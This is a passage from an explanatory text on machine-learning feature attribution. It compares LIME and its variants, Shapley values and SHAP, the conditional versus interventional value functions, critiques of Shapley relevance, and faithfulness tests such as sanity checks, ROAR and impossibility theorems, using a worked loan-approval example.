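
Having few components seems to matter more for stability than having meaningful ones. Telnoff and colleagues measured stability by how similarly repeated runs ranked the regions of a document, where 1 means identical rankings. The average was 0.43 for Quickshift (another superpixel algorithm), 0.79 for SLIC and 0.93 for text boxes. They argue that components should match the structure of a document, but a plain grid of 16 rectangles was even more stable, at 0.98. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes lowered their stability to 0.62.

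Stability also varies with the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports stability scores of 0.64 to 0.83 for LIME explanations of business classifiers, lower than those for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. On a German credit dataset, LIME scored 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for a boosted ensemble.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that instability means at least some explanations are wrong. Stable explanations can also be wrong. A's surrogate used all eight masks, so it would be identical in every run, but it still misses the interaction. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable, but only by reusing the same arbitrary sample.

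### Later versions

Knab and colleagues list 48 variants of LIME designed to fix such problems. One approach is to sample more copies. Each time Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME selects a feature, it tests whether that feature would probably beat the runner-up again with fresh copies. If not, it estimates how many copies it needs and starts again. On the sepsis network, S-LIME raised the overlap between runs to between 0.78 and 1, but it could use up to 100,000 copies instead of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues still warn that a linear model with a few features may be a poor imitation of such a network.

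GLIME draws its copies close to the input, so fewer are wasted. *Green LIME* (2025) chooses the copies using the statistical theory of experimental design. DLIME avoids random copies by fitting the surrogate to training examples similar to the input. Its results are repeatable, but *OptiLIME* (2020) argues that the surrogate may be inaccurate where there are few training examples. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit.

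Other variants replace the linear surrogate with a model that can represent interactions between features. LIMEtree and LORE use decision trees, and QLIME uses a quadratic model. A tree could represent A's case exactly, but the explanation would no longer be one number per feature.

It is hard to say which variant is best, because Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of them, and many papers compare a new version only with the original LIME. Poor fit also remains a basic problem. In Telnoff and colleagues' study of documents, explanations from the original type of linear surrogate accounted for only 22% to 57% of the variation in the network's output, depending on the components. Sarpong and Commey warn that a model's owner can manipulate feature scores to make them look harmless.

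### Compared with explanation vectors and global surrogates

An explanation vector describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood, and LIME describes a finite one. The gradient of A's score is (0, 1, 1), while the LIME coefficients with equal weights are (1, 0.5, 0.5). They disagree about income because of saturation. The LIME coefficients happen to equal A's contributions from Integrated Gradients, but LIME doesn't guarantee completeness. With a width of 1, they add up to 2.46 instead of 2. (KernelSHAP, a related method, chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values.)

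Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with the Parzen window version of explanation vectors. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words it relied on. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average, and the Parzen vectors found far fewer. This is a fair test of the Parzen approximation, which works poorly with thousands of possible words, but not of gradients in general, because the exact gradient of a logistic regression would have identified every word with a nonzero weight.

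Because LIME's neighbourhood is finite, it can credit features that the model does not use for the input being explained. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) illustrate this in *Regional Explanations* with a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is at most zero, and x₃ and x₄ otherwise. Even for an input with x₆ below zero, LIME can credit x₃ and x₄, because some of the altered copies have x₆ above zero. The same can happen to B, the applicant with a bad payment record. If switching features "off" means replacing B's record with a clean one and setting income and savings to zero, the equal-weight coefficients are (1, 0.5, −0.5), which gives savings half a point although they add nothing to B's score.

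Whether this is an error depends on the question. B's savings would count if the record were clean, but the explanation would mislead someone who wants to know how the model treated B's actual application. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping inputs for which the same features matter and giving each input its group's scores. They compute these scores by refitting without each feature, so the scores concern accuracy, unlike LIME's.

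A *global surrogate* approximates the model over a whole dataset. R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate {iml}* describes a typical tool, which fits a decision tree to a model's predictions, with at most two levels of tests by default. For the loan model, such a tree might first reject everyone without a clean record, then approve the rest if their savings exceed 0.5. Savings affect the tree's result only when the record is clean, an interaction that A's coefficients don't show.

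The tree is correct for everyone who earns at least the required amount, including A and B. But it would approve an applicant with a clean record, savings of 1 and only a fifth of the required income. The model gives this applicant a score of 1.2 and refuses them. If few such people appear in the dataset, the tree will match the model's decisions almost perfectly overall but still explain the decisions about these people incorrectly.

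## Shapley values: dividing an output among features

A's savings and payment record earn one point together, and a path from the baseline gives more of that point to whichever feature changes later. The *Shapley value* removes this dependence on order by averaging each feature's contribution over every order. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for game theory, to divide winnings among players who had cooperated. For a classifier, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for an input and its output when it is given none of the features.

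The calculation adds one feature at a time and credits each with the change in output when it arrives. A has three features, which can arrive in six orders. If every feature that has not yet arrived has the value 0, the credits are:

| Order of arrival | Income | Savings | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| income, record, savings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| savings, income, record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
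| savings, record, income | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| record, income, savings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| record, savings, income | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Income adds a point wherever it comes in the order. Savings add a point only if they come after the record, which happens in half of the orders.

The general formula uses a *value function* v(S), which says what the model outputs when only the features in the set S count as known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

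φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. For A's savings, the change in output is 1 when S is {record}, which has a share of 1/6, and when S is {income, record}, which has a share of 1/3. It is 0 for the other sets, so the total is 1/2.

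Shapley proved that no other division satisfies these four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: this is completeness, with the output when no features are known as the starting point.
- *Symmetry*: two features get equal contributions if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

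Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, construct the contributions in a way that makes this result easier to see. They split the output into one amount for each set of features, equal to what the set adds jointly beyond the amounts for its smaller subsets. For A, the amount is 1 for income alone, 1 for savings and record together, and 0 for every other set. The dummy axiom gives features outside a set none of its amount, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among those inside it. Additivity then lets us sum each feature's shares, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.5) again.

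Integrated Gradients happens to give A the same three numbers for this model. If x2²·x3 replaces x2·x3, Integrated Gradients gives savings 2/3 of the joint point and the record 1/3, because their slopes along the straight path become 2α² and α². The Shapley values stay at one half each, because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The Shapley calculation never uses an applicant with half of A's savings, so it does not reflect how the output rises in between. It also needs no gradient. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Integrated Gradients does not apply to tree ensembles because they lack one.

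### From game theory to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to fix the error that arises in single-feature removal when features can replace each other. Their example is the expression (1 OR 1). Hiding either value leaves the output at 1, so removal assigns both values a contribution of zero. With both hidden, the expected output is 3/4, because the output is 1 in three of the four possible cases. Revealing one value raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each value therefore contributes 1/4 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second, an average of 1/8.

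In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko handled unknown features by retraining the classifier on every subset of features. Their 2010 method keeps the trained classifier and averages its output over all possible values of the unknown features, treating those values as equally likely. This avoids retraining, but the number of subsets still doubles with each extra feature, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. The method therefore estimates each feature's Shapley value from a random sample of feature orders.

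The approach became popular through Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who named it SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. (*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had used the name "expectation Shapley" values.) They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier Shapley methods all produce explanations of the same form,

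g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is not. They then asked which contributions φᵢ have three properties. *Local accuracy* means that g equals the model's output for the input being explained. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from that input gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, the feature's contribution does not fall.

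Lundberg and Lee conclude that only Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem as they state it needs one more condition, because a method that always added income first, then savings, then the record would also have them. That method would give A the contributions (1, 0, 1). The proof in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a form of symmetry as a condition, which rules out such methods.

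Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) use a model of disease risk in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* to show that consistency is an improvement for trees. The model gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is 20. An older method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average at its split. The tree splits on fever first and then on cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the first split raises the average from 20 to 40 and the second raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.

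Suppose that cough adds another 10 points of risk by itself. The new tree tests cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90. Cough now matters more, but its credit drops from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people, not selected for technical expertise, to divide the 60 points in the original model, and the most popular answer was an equal split. This supports the symmetry axiom for a simple case in which two symptoms play identical roles.

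### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular set of weights. With M features, an altered copy that keeps s of them gets the weight

(M − 1)/[C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The formula gives infinite weight to the copy that keeps everything and the copy that keeps nothing, which means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients of this surrogate are the Shapley values.

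For A, the other six copies each have a weight of 1/3. The coefficients are (1, 0.5, 0.5), the same as for LIME with equal weights, but the intercept rises from −0.25 to 0 and the prediction for A rises from 1.75 to the correct 2. The surrogate is still wrong for some of the six copies.

Unlike LIME, which favours copies that resemble the original, KernelSHAP gives as much weight to copies that have lost nearly every feature as to copies that keep nearly all of them, because the former show what a feature does almost alone. With ten features, a copy that keeps nine or only one has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. For more than a few features, the software runs the model on only a sample of the copies, so its results are estimates. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

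TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of a tree. To find the output when some features are unknown, it follows the matching branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights their outputs by their shares of the training examples. Doing this separately for every set of features takes time proportional to TL·2^M for M features and T trees with at most L leaves each. TreeSHAP instead sends all the sets down the tree at once and records what share of the sets of each size reaches each branch. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights sets by size.

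This reduces the time to TLD², where D is the depth of the trees. With 100 features and a depth of 10, a factor of about 10³⁰ falls to 100. Because Shapley values are additive, the values for an ensemble that adds up its trees are the sums of the values for the single trees. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a model with 1,000 trees of this depth in 0.08 seconds.

### What the model outputs when a feature is unknown

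TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values only under its own rule for handling unknown features. Similarly, the uniqueness proofs assume that someone has already chosen a value function. Sarpong and Commey describe this decision as "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this family of methods.

Shapley values depend partly on which output is divided. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, A's Shapley values are (1, 0.5, 0.5) for the score and about (0.21, 0.11, 0.11) for the approval probability. For the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, they are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because A needs all three features to pass the threshold. Income is therefore the most important feature for the score and the probability but ties with the others for the decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that even the sign of a feature's Shapley value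 can differ between one model's probability, log-odds and decision, and concluded that no model has a unique Shapley explanation.

The other part is what "unknown" means. Three rules are common:

- The *single-reference* rule fills in unknown features from one baseline x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). The table of six orders used this rule, and its results depend on the baseline just as those of Integrated Gradients do.
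- The *interventional* rule, also called marginal, averages over the values that unknown features take in the whole dataset: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The *conditional* rule averages only over inputs that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose that only A's income is known. The interventional rule combines it with the savings and records of all past applicants. The conditional rule uses only applicants who earned the same as A, and who probably saved more than most. The two rules agree if the features are independent. (Names vary. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls the interventional rule a random baseline and uses "interventional" for a rule that follows the causal links between features.)

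A two-feature example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far the results can diverge. The model is f = x1 and never reads x2. Both features are 0 or 1, each half of the time, and they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the calculations are:

| Rule | Neither known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known | Shapley values (x1, x2) |
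|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |

Under the conditional rule, x2 gets half of the credit even though the model ignores it, because x2 being 1 implies that x1 is 1 too. The interventional rule correctly gives x2 no credit, but computing this requires running the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur.

A second model averages the two features. Its output equals the first model's on all real data, and the conditional rule gives both models the values (0.25, 0.25). The interventional rule gives (0.5, 0) for the model that copies x1 and (0.25, 0.25) for the one that averages. These values differ only because the interventional rule also evaluates the models on inputs that don't occur in the real data.

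### The dispute over the two rules

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to calculate, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which in practice means using the interventional rule. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages properly.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake and think the supposed approximation is the right definition. They distinguish an applicant's real savings from the number someone types into the program. Savings may be linked to income in the world, but inside the program each input is a separate cause of the output. To find the effect of one input, we therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise be. This is an intervention in the sense of causal inference, and it leads to the interventional rule, which requires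 no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule on similar grounds. The dummy axiom is supposed to guarantee that an unused feature gets a contribution of zero. Under the conditional rule, the axiom still holds for the value function v but not for the model f, because v depends on correlations in the data as well as on f. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the conditional rule gave nonzero contributions to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model uses a feature it was supposed to ignore.

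The conditional rule also fails when data are sparse. If a patient shares no exact value with anyone else in the data, for body mass index, blood pressure or any other feature, then any one measurement identifies that patient. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same contribution, regardless of the model. Grouping patients with similar values avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the contributions depended on how wide the groups were, and they saw no clear way to choose the width. They prefer the single-reference rule, which they call Baseline Shapley.

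Sundararajan and Najmi disagree with Janzing and colleagues about another case. A model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If x1 is 2 for 90% of the population and x2 is 2 for only 10%, their contributions are 0.1 and 0.9 under either rule. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry because the model treats the features identically. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible because the rarer value explains more of the difference from the average output. The disagreement disappears once it is explicit that the contributions describe how this input differs from a population in which the two features are distributed differently.

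The main argument for the conditional rule is that it avoids off-data inputs, such as a pregnant man. An engineer has little reason to trust a model's output for such inputs, and scores that depend on them can change from one retraining to the next. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, though it notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and must be approximated. Giving credit to unused features can also be useful. Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes that reveal it. The interventional rule gives ethnicity a value of zero because the model doesn't use it, while the conditional rule gives it a nonzero value when ethnicity predicts the model's output. A regulator may want to know about that relationship.

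Someone debugging a program should therefore generally use the interventional rule and check how strongly the features are correlated. The conditional rule is better for finding out what a feature's value reveals about the output.

Neither rule measures what would happen if an applicant actually saved more. Raskutti and colleagues count a feature as causally relevant only if changing it in the world would change the distribution of the outcome. Janzing and colleagues' intervention changes an input to the program, which can greatly change the prediction without affecting repayment. *cc-Shapley* (2026) tries to account for outside causes by setting the known context features through a causal intervention before measuring what another feature reveals about the outcome. This generally requires a causal model of the data, which most SHAP users do not have.

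### Can an irrelevant feature be the most important?

Critics such as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), had reported practical problems with these scores. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a more radical claim, which is that Shapley values mislead even when a computer calculates them exactly. Their argument runs as follows:

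1. A set of features is *sufficient* for a decision if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee.
2. A feature is *relevant* to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Otherwise it is irrelevant.
3. A good importance score gives zero to irrelevant features and something other than zero to relevant ones. It therefore never ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.
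4. For some classifiers and inputs, Shapley values do rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.
5. People who use Shapley values to find the features that mattered will therefore sometimes look at the wrong ones.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a small example with four yes-or-no features, which is easier to follow as an alarm. The alarm sounds when the mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors detects smoke. At the moment, the switch is off, no sensor detects smoke, and the alarm is silent.

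The three sensor readings guarantee silence whatever the position of the switch, and no set of features that leaves out a sensor does. The sensors are therefore relevant and the switch is irrelevant. To calculate the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 combinations of the features as equally likely. The alarm sounds in 3 of them, so the average output is 3/16. The switch gets a Shapley value of 0.172 and each sensor gets −0.120. The four values add up to −3/16, which is the output for silence, 0, minus the average, but the irrelevant switch has the largest value in absolute terms.

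The features in this example are independent, so the interventional and conditional rules give identical results. Choosing between them does not help.

The opposite error also occurs. In another of their functions, x1 decides whether the output copies x2 or x3. When all three are 1, x1 is relevant because x1 and x2 together guarantee the output. Yet the Shapley value of x1 is 0, because learning x1 raises the expected output by 1/4 when only x2 is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only x3 is known.

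Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. As shares of inputs rather than functions, the figures are about 10% and 0.16%. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that such functions also exist for any larger number of features. These results don't show how often trained classifiers behave this way, because most possible functions are very different from a model that has learned from data.

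They also tested the SHAP software against exact Shapley values on six datasets with yes-or-no features. SHAP ranked the features in exactly the right order for 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%). This criticism concerns SHAP's approximation and would hold even if the rest of the argument were wrong.

### Replies to the argument

The third step is the most open to challenge. Shapley values divide the difference between an output and the average output, while relevance concerns what guarantees a decision. Someone who learns that the mute switch is off should expect the alarm to sound more often, in 3 of 8 cases instead of 3 of 16. The switch pushes the output up and the sensors push it down by more, as the signs of their Shapley values show. Giving the switch a nonzero value is also consistent with the dummy axiom, because the switch changes the output whenever exactly one sensor detects smoke. A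 score can correctly measure a feature's share of the difference from the average and still be large for a feature that a list of guarantees would leave out.

Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate the point about signs and reject it. In their view, the switch played no part in keeping the alarm silent, and it is not in any minimal set of changes that would make the alarm sound. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero, which a reader could easily take to cover the switch.

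The distinction matters for applicant B, whose bad record alone guarantees the refusal and is therefore the only relevant feature. Yet B's Shapley values for the score, measured from (0, 0, 0), are (1, 0, 0), as with Integrated Gradients, and would mislead anyone looking for the reason for the refusal. The critique therefore refutes a common interpretation of Shapley values, but it does not show that they fail to measure what their definition says.

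Another reply keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision and to 0 otherwise. For the alarm, the switch now gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. For B, the record gets 1 and the other features get 0. In general, only irrelevant features get zero. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, when it completes a minimal sufficient set. Its contribution is never negative, because fixing more features never destroys a guarantee, so its average is positive.

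Huang and Marques-Silva object to the amount of computation any such repair would require. A method that gave zero to exactly the irrelevant features would also determine which features are relevant. That problem is NP-complete for one family of classifiers they study, so no fast algorithm for it can exist unless P = NP. Their own alternative ranks features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight given to small sets, and can require listing exponentially many sets. However, worst-case results do not settle what is feasible. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that solvers for one broad class of hard optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

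The new value function has its own drawbacks. A guarantee must hold for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur, so a single unrealistic input can make a feature relevant. The function also ignores changes in probability that fall short of a guarantee. A feature that raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 99% gets no credit for that increase until some set of features makes refusal certain.

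### Interactions and uncertainty

Shapley values divide the joint point between A's savings and record without revealing that it was joint. Lundberg and colleagues extend the method with *SHAP interaction values*, which report pairs of features separately. For features i and j, they start from the quantity

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which is the amount by which the pair adds more to S together than the two features add separately. They take a weighted average over all sets S that contain neither feature, and give half to each of the two. Subtracting a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value leaves its *main effect*. For savings and record, the quantity is 1 whether or not income is known, so A's results are:

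| | Income | Savings | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Record | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The diagonal holds the main effects, and each row adds up to the feature's Shapley value. The table shows that savings don't help A without a clean record, which neither the LIME coefficients nor the Shapley values could show. But the table gets long, since a model with 30 features has 30 main effects and 435 pairs. Interactions among three or more features are still spread over the pairs. For tree ensembles, the calculation takes about M times as long as ordinary TreeSHAP.

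Shapley values also come without any indication of how certain they are, which matters when scientists use them to learn about the world and not just about one model. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, observe that earlier work mostly measured the uncertainty of the values for one fixed model. But a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. Their method, RuleSHAP, takes this into account in four steps:

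1. Fit a linear model and calculate what it leaves unexplained.
2. Train a random forest on the remainder, and turn the paths through its trees into yes-or-no rules such as "x1 is above 0.5 and x3 is above 0.8".
3. Fit a Bayesian regression on the original features and the rules together. This produces many plausible sets of coefficients instead of one.
4. Calculate interventional Shapley values for each set of coefficients, and report the range that contains most of them.

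If the forest and the regression use the same outcomes, the forest has already built the rules to fit those outcomes, so the rules fit too well and the ranges come out too narrow. RuleSHAP therefore trains each tree on simulated outcomes, which it makes by adding random noise to a first forest's predictions.

The method gives a range for each feature and each person. If the range for one patient's glucose level excludes zero, the data support an effect of glucose on that patient's prediction, even if other patients show none. Spadaccini and colleagues applied the method to cholesterol and blood pressure in HELIUS, a large health study, and found nonlinear interactions among features such as age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index and glucose. In their simulations, the method recovered the real effects and marked the effects of pure noise features as not significant. Fokkema presented the method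 at the European Conference on Data Analysis in September 2026, according to RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*.

RuleSHAP gives these ranges for its own model of rules, so it cannot put error bars on the scores of an opaque classifier that a lender already uses. The ranges also assume the interventional rule, so they cover the uncertainty from limited data but not the difference that another value function would make.

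## Faithfulness and agreement: testing whether the scores can be believed

An uncertainty range shows how precise a score is, but a precise score can still misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a score reflects what the model computes. It differs from *plausibility*, which is how right a score looks to a person, and from *stability*, which here means how little a score changes after retraining.

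The loan model shows that scores can have some of these properties without the others. It approves an applicant with a clean record, savings of 1.6 and no income. Scores that credit this approval entirely to savings and payment record are faithful, but a loan officer might well take them for a mistake. A list that always ranks income first is stable and looks plausible, but it doesn't depend on the model at all. Faithfulness also depends on what a score is meant to measure. A score of zero for A's income is faithful as a sensitivity but not as a contribution.

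Anyone can check the loan model's scores against its formula, but opaque models have no known correct scores to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody would need to estimate importance if they already knew it. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

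### Randomising the network

One test is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether its explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map stays the same after either change, it cannot help an engineer learn what the network has learned.

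Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of a large image network, the maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar to the original. But when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

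The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input, so black pixels score zero whatever the gradient is. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up even if the gradient is random.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the maps closely resembled its output. The edges of an object often coincide with what a person expects the network to use, so a map of edges can be plausible without being faithful. The resemblance comes partly from the design of image networks. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern changes at edges, so even random filters can produce a map of edges.

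Passing these tests is only weak evidence for a method. A map of random numbers generated from the weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present the tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a final judgment of it.

Later work suggests that failing the sanity checks is not decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. For example, one network had to recognise a digit and another a shape in the same kind of picture. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either one. A likely explanation is that when a photograph has one main object, a trained network and a random one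 can both produce maps that highlight it.

### Deleting the features with the highest scores

A *deletion test* removes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much the model's output or accuracy falls. A better ranking should produce a faster fall. However, deletion creates off-data inputs. A classifier may fail on a photograph full of grey pixels because its training data included no such images, not because the deleted pixels were important.

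Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of the unaltered photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. More than four-fifths of the original fall therefore occurred because the altered images looked unfamiliar to the first network.

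This led them to propose ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat with the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

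They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They gave it the worst possible ranking, with the four useful features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy correctly held until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to disappear.

On three photograph datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of it did far better than random. One averages the squares of those maps, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

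A good ROAR result does not prove faithfulness, because VarGrad does well on ROAR and can still give unfaithful scores. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every noisy copy of the input, so its variance is zero. VarGrad applied to gradients would therefore score every feature zero, however large its weight.

A basic weakness of ROAR is that it tests the scores on a retrained network rather than the one that produced them. It measures how much information about the class the deleted pixels held, which is close to what refitting without a feature measures. If a model relies on one of two duplicate columns, a faithful ranking that puts this column first will look worthless, because the retrained model can use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features delay the fall in accuracy, and they delete pixels in stages partly to detect when the last copy disappears.

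The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map highlights exactly the strokes of a handwritten 8, deleting them may leave an 8-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduces a method that did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth. Smoothing the new method's maps closed the gap, although it added no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A plausible reason is that deleting scattered pixels leaves similar neighbours in place, while deleting a whole patch removes the information entirely.

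### What contributions cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that testing cannot remove. It applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties.

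Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a short distance from its present value. For example, would slightly more income raise the score or lower it? The user sees only the contributions and applies some rule to choose between "rising" and "falling". Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

- *Specificity* is the probability that the rule answers "rising" when the model is rising.
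- *Sensitivity* is the probability that it answers "falling" when the model is falling.

Both are worst cases over all the models of that kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the contributions and answers "falling" at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. No rule based on the contributions can guarantee a higher total than random guessing.

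Two models can respond differently to a change in a feature even when a complete method gives that feature the same contribution in both. For example, two models might use only income, with a baseline income of 0. The first model's output is half the income. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as income goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 0.5 for each further unit. At an income of 2, both models output 1. Both output 0 at the baseline, so any complete method gives income a contribution of 1 in both. Yet more income would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

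Any rule based on the contributions has to treat these two models alike. If it outputs "falling" with probability r for a contribution of 1, it is right about the falling model with probability r and the rising one with probability 1 − r, and these add up to 1.

The general proof extends the same trick. A contribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, while the user is asking about inputs close to the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues can bend the function somewhere in between to pair any behaviour near the applicant with any contribution they like. This works only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about and the class of possible models is rich enough to include the bent functions. Neural networks with ReLUs meet the second condition unless they are very small.

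The theorem covers any question about how a model responds to nearby changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues work out three cases:

- *Local sensitivity*: does a tiny change in the feature affect the output?
- *Recourse*: should a person raise or lower the feature to get a better result?
- *Spurious features*: does the output depend on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

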